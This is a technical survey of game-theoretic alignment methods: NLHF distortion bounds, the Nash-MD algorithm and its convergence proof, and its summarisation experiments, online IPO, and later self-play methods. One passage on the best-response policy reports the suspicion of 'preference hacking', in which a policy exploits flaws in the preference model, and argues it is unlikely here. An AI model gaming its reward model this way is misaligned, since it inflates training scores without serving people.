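Majority rule ignores how much people care. In the colour example, red is everyone's first or second choice while two people rank blue last, so red might well give more satisfaction overall. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study this problem in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. An alignment method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy the method produces, so the best possible distortion is 1.

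They assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses between responses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model. A number b sets how sharply choices follow utilities. They also assume unlimited comparisons and treat each prompt separately. The distortion of NLHF is then at most

(b/2) · (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b))

or roughly b/2 when b is large. At b = 5, where people choose a response of utility 1 over one of utility 0 more than 99% of the time, this is about 2.5, so the policy could deliver as little as 39% of the best average utility.

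No method can guarantee a better result if each person provides only one comparison and there are many possible responses. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a small minority gets great value from one response and everyone else gets slight value from all the others. With the right group sizes, every comparison splits 50–50, so the data can't be used to identify the valuable response.

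NLHF reaches this limit because its policy wins at least half the time against every other policy, including the one with the highest average utility, and a policy whose average utility is too low cannot do that. The utility guarantee also holds in the regularised game, but only relative to policies no further from μ than NLHF's policy is, which is the same restriction that applies to the win rate.

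For RLHF, the distortion without a KL constraint is at least about b when b is large, twice that of NLHF. With a constraint, it can grow exponentially in b. This strongly favours NLHF, but the exponential result relies on comparison data very different from what the reference policy produces. It is not known whether such growth can occur when the data matches the policy. These are also worst cases over populations whose members disagree. If everyone has the same utilities, RLHF recovers them from unlimited data and finds the best policy within the constraint, whereas NLHF may give up some average utility for a higher win rate.

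### An alternative in which one player moves first

Pásztor and colleagues replace the simultaneous game with a Stackelberg game, in which a leader answers first and a follower sees that answer before trying to improve on it. Without a KL penalty, the leader does not need to randomise. With the 45%, 30% and 25% groups above, it always answers A, the hardest response to beat, although C still beats A 55% of the time. The follower answers each response with the one that beats it, so a user who keeps asking for another answer sees all three within three tries. In tests on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, a preference model rated the leader level with Nash-MD-PG, the NLHF paper's training algorithm. It preferred the follower's answers to those of Nash-MD-PG 59% of the time, but using the follower requires generating a second response.

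## Nash-MD: the algorithm, its experiments and later tests

Nash-MD computes a sequence of policies that approaches the regularised equilibrium, and it derives each policy from the previous one in two steps. "MD" stands for mirror descent, a family of optimisation methods. The form used here updates probabilities by multiplying them.

The first step mixes the current policy π_t with the reference policy μ:

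π_t^μ(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ)

Here η is the learning rate. This is a geometric mixture, meaning that it averages the logarithms of the two probabilities. The second step raises or lowers each response's probability according to its win rate against the mixture:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t^μ(y) · e^(η · P(y ≻ π_t^μ))

In the three-person cycle, y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3 and y3 beats y1, each two times in three. If the current policy and the reference policy μ are both (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), their mixture is the same, and the win rates against it are 0.517, 0.450 and 0.533. With η = 1, multiplying each probability by e to the power of its win rate and rescaling gives about (0.508, 0.285, 0.207). In proportion, y3 gains most because it beats the most common response, and y2 shrinks because it loses to that response. In the next update, the mixing step pulls the policy part of the way back toward μ.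 The regularised equilibrium is about (0.463, 0.236, 0.301) with τ = 0.1, and would be one third each without the penalty.

Ordinary mirror descent on this game regularizes toward μ in the same way but computes win rates against the current policy. Nash-MD computes them against the mixture, and its convergence proof depends on this change.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Munos and colleagues prove that each update satisfies

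KL(π*, π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π*, π_t) + 2η²

where π* is the regularised equilibrium. The first term shrinks the distance to π* by a fixed fraction, and the second allows for overshooting. The proof uses the fact that π* wins at least half the time against any opponent in the regularised game. Mixing in the reference policy contributes exactly the KL terms needed to turn the ordinary win rate against the mixture into the regularised one. Large steps shrink the distance faster but overshoot more, so the learning rate has to fall over time. With η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)), the result after T updates is Theorem 1 of the paper:

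KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1))

The bound applies to the current policy, a property called last-iterate convergence. In fictitious play, an older method in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past strategies, only the average is sure to converge, and the current policy may keep circling the equilibrium. The experiments used models with 770 million parameters. Averaging over 10,000 updates of a model that size could mean storing 7.7 trillion parameters, compared with about 1.5 billion for Nash-MD's two models.

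The bound is too loose to reveal much about the experiments, which used τ = 0.008 and 10,000 updates. With those values it is about 12.5, so the trained policy could give the equilibrium's responses about 270,000 times less probability than the equilibrium does (in the geometric average) and still satisfy the bound. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take 1.25 million updates. Actual convergence may be much faster than the worst case, but the theorem does not show that it is.

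### From the theorem to a language model

The theorem also assumes a table with one probability per response, and no such table can hold every possible text. Nash-MD-PG, the version for neural networks, draws a response y from the current policy and an opposing response y′ from the mixture, then asks the preference model which is better. It changes the network's parameters in the direction

∇log π(y|x) · [P(y ≻ y′|x) − 1/2 − τ · log(π(y|x)/μ(y|x))]

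A response becomes more likely if it wins by enough to outweigh the penalty for departing from μ. This update is a single gradient step, whereas the analysed algorithm solves the whole reweighting problem at each iteration.

In the theorem, the reference policy's share of the mixture, β, equals ητ, which falls to 0.125 by update 14 and to 0.0002 by update 10,000. In the experiments, the researchers choose β separately and keep it constant. Munos and colleagues suggest shrinking it toward zero in future work.

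A further difference comes from sampling. Drawing from the true geometric mixture would require a sum over all possible responses, so Nash-MD-PG mixes the two models' probabilities one token at a time, which can give different results. Suppose both models start with token A or B equally often and agree on everything after A. After B, one model gives the two possible next tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 10% and 90%. With β = 0.5, token-by-token mixing starts with B half the time, but the true mixture does so only 37.5% of the time because it gives less weight to responses on which the models disagree. Munos and colleagues do not analyse the effect of this difference.

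### The summarisation experiment

The test task was summarising Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. All policies started from the same supervised fine-tuned T5X-L model, and a 3-billion-parameter preference model supplied the training signal. PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger Google model, then judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of policies, so the sampling error is at most 2.3 percentage points. The table gives the win rates of the main policies.

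| Policy | Against the starting model | Against RLHF | Against β = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 99.0% | – | 40.2% |
| Self-play (β = 0) | 98.3% | 48.9% | 40.8% |
| Nash-MD-PG, β = 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% | – |
| Nash-MD-PG, β = 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% | 42.5% |
| Nash-MD-PG, β = 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% | 47.0% |
| Nash-MD-PG, β = 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% | 36.9% |
| Nash-MD-PG, β = 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
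| Best response (β = 1) | 94.3% | 14.8% | 16.3% |

A small share of the reference policy in the opponent gave the best results, and a large share gave much worse ones. The ranking of the small shares is less certain, because across them the win rate against RLHF drops from 59.8% to 51.9% and then rises to 56.1%. These changes are larger than judging error would explain and may reflect chance differences between training runs.

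The best-response policy was trained only to beat the starting model, yet in PaLM 2's comparisons it did so less often than any other trained policy. Munos and colleagues suspect "preference hacking", in which a policy exploits flaws in the preference model. But hacking should produce a high score on the training measure and a low one from PaLM 2. The best-response policy also had the lowest score against the starting model on the training measure, which includes the KL penalties. It scored 93.3%, compared with 98.6% for β = 0.125. It seems more likely that training had not found the best response, because nearly every response beats a weak opponent, which leaves little signal for telling better responses from worse ones.

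The comparison with RLHF also depended on the judge. On the training measure, self-play beat RLHF 74.1% of the time and the version with β = 0.125 beat it 76.9% of the time. With PaLM 2 as judge, self-play's lead disappeared. Munos and colleagues say the experiments are not meant to show that one method is superior, because RLHF and NLHF relied on different learned models and they did not fully tune each method.

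The results also do not test the argument from cycles. The β = 0.125 policy beat all thirteen others, so a single ranking can put it first. RLHF, self-play and β = 0.5 do form a cycle, but its largest margin is 1.1 points, well within the sampling error.

### Online IPO and self-play

Calandriello's first-author sequel compared Nash-MD-PG with IPO, the group's earlier method, which trains on fixed pairs of responses. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, the IPO loss is

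(log[π(y⁺)μ(y⁻) / (π(y⁻)μ(y⁺))] − 1/(2τ))²

The logarithm measures how far training has shifted the odds between the two responses relative to the reference policy. The loss is lowest when this shift is exactly 1/(2τ), so it penalizes both larger and smaller shifts. However, some raters may label the same pair the other way round. If a share p prefers y to y′, the best shift for that pair alone is (p − 1/2)/τ. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.1, the shift is 1, which multiplies the odds of y over y′ by e, or about 2.7. DPO's loss has no such target and keeps falling as the odds of the preferred response grow.

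Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, replace the fixed pairs with pairs that the current policy has just generated and a preference model has labelled. They prove that the expected gradient of this "online IPO" points in the same direction as the self-play update, because both responses come from the same policy. Averaged over the second response, the label for y becomes its win rate against the current policy, and the shift in odds becomes the KL penalty on y, up to a constant that does not affect the gradient. Those are the two quantities in the Nash-MD-PG update with β = 0. The only stationary point of online IPO is therefore the regularised Nash equilibrium, although IPO was not designed with a game in mind. Online DPO does not share this property. With only two possible responses, its stationary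 point differs from the equilibrium unless people are evenly split.

The same paper introduces IPO-MD, which draws both responses from the geometric mixture. IPO-MD and Nash-MD-PG have the same fixed point for a given β, but when β is above zero, that point is not the equilibrium of the original game. Mixing the fixed-point policy with μ gives an equilibrium of a game with a penalty of τ/(1 − β) instead of τ, which is 14% larger at β = 0.125. With the settings that did best in the first paper, the fixed point was therefore near the original equilibrium but not equal to it.

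Calandriello and colleagues again tested on summarisation, this time of news articles, and tuned each method separately. They trained each with three random seeds and used PaLM 2 as the judge. Nash-MD-PG won 72.9% of comparisons against the reward-based baseline but only 37.9% against online IPO. The setup of the first comparison favoured Nash-MD-PG, because the researchers chose its settings by how well it beat a fixed baseline checkpoint and let it train for up to 30,000 steps, while they selected the baseline after 10,000.

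These results weaken the case for the mixture. IPO-MD, which uses it, won 48.5% of the time against online IPO, which does not, and the difference is within the variation between seeds. IPO-MD also beat Nash-MD-PG 60.8% of the time, even though the two have the same fixed point for the same β. This is probably because each IPO update adjusts the probabilities of both responses in a pair, while a Nash-MD-PG update adjusts only one. Online DPO, which does not aim for the equilibrium, performed about as well as Nash-MD-PG.

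### Whether self-play converges

If online IPO is self-play, its success raises the question of whether self-play reliably reaches the equilibrium. Munos and colleagues say in an appendix that they do not expect the current policy to converge, even with a table of probabilities, but in the main text they cite a proof that it does. The proof comes from a 2024 paper by Lior Shani and colleagues, including Calandriello and Munos, which extends preference learning to conversations of several turns, where the value of a reply depends partly on what follows. The guaranteed speed of that paper's algorithm depends on the smallest probability that the reference policy gives to any possible response, which is tiny for long texts. Nash-MD's bound does not depend on this probability.

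Tiapkin and colleagues prove that self-play converges for policies with adjustable parameters, such as neural networks, if certain regularity conditions hold and the KL penalty is strong enough. With a weak penalty, the policy may swing back and forth because the opponent changes as fast as the policy does. They do not know whether the penalty must be this strong, but in small games with weak penalties they saw self-play get worse at times during training.

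Their remedy, Nash Prox, adds a second KL penalty that keeps the policy close to a slowly updated average of its recent versions. Because this average follows the policy during training, the penalty stabilizes each step without changing the final target. On an artificial game with built-in cycles, Nash Prox came closer to the equilibrium than online IPO, online DPO and Nash-MD.

They then trained Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, and used a larger Gemma model as the final judge. Nash Prox won 56.3% of comparisons against online IPO and 53.4% against online DPO. Online DPO beat online IPO 52.8% of the time, the reverse of the 2024 result. The ranking of these methods therefore seems to depend on the model, the task and the tuning.

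Nash-MD was not part of the language-model test. Tiapkin and colleagues estimated that existing code would need about 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration, mainly because of sampling from the geometric mixture. Nash-MD has to run both the current model and the reference model to generate each token of the opponent's response. Online IPO avoids this by drawing both responses from the current policy.

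### Other routes to the equilibrium

Several other groups have also moved away from the mixture. Zhang and colleagues' INPO has the policy play against itself and trains directly on preference pairs, without estimating each response's win rate. COMAL, as Tiapkin and colleagues describe it, repeatedly solves a game with a KL penalty, using each solution as the next reference policy, to get closer to the equilibrium of the game without a penalty. Chen and colleagues seek that equilibrium with "optimistic" updates, which use the latest result as a forecast of the next one. They prove that, after an initial period, the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every possible response some probability, which rules out any game with a Condorcet winner and is hard to reconcile with a language model that can also produce gibberish.

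These methods can still miss good responses that the policy rarely generates. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which the number of samples INPO needs grows exponentially with 1/τ. Their alternative, DENPO, searches for opponents that expose poorly explored parts of the game. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DENPO's best setting scored 58.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and INPO's scored 53.7%, although INPO was slightly ahead at the default step size. The training feedback came from a Skywork reward model, which cannot represent cyclic preferences, so the gain must come from better exploration or more stable training.

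Hosseini and colleagues' Best-of-Nash method samples up to 64 responses to a prompt, compares every pair with a preference model, and picks one at random, with probabilities set by the equilibrium of the resulting game. It does not change the model's parameters. On 100 Reddit posts, it raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.5%, about level with a version of the model fine-tuned with DPO. With 64 responses, it needs 2,016 comparisons per prompt.

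None of the papers above reports using Nash-MD to train a released model. Tiapkin and colleagues ran their language-model experiments in TRL, a widely used open-source fine-tuning library, but did not include Nash-MD. Calandriello and colleagues named a conversational model with more than 100 billion parameters as the next step, but the largest policies trained in the experiments above have 8 billion.
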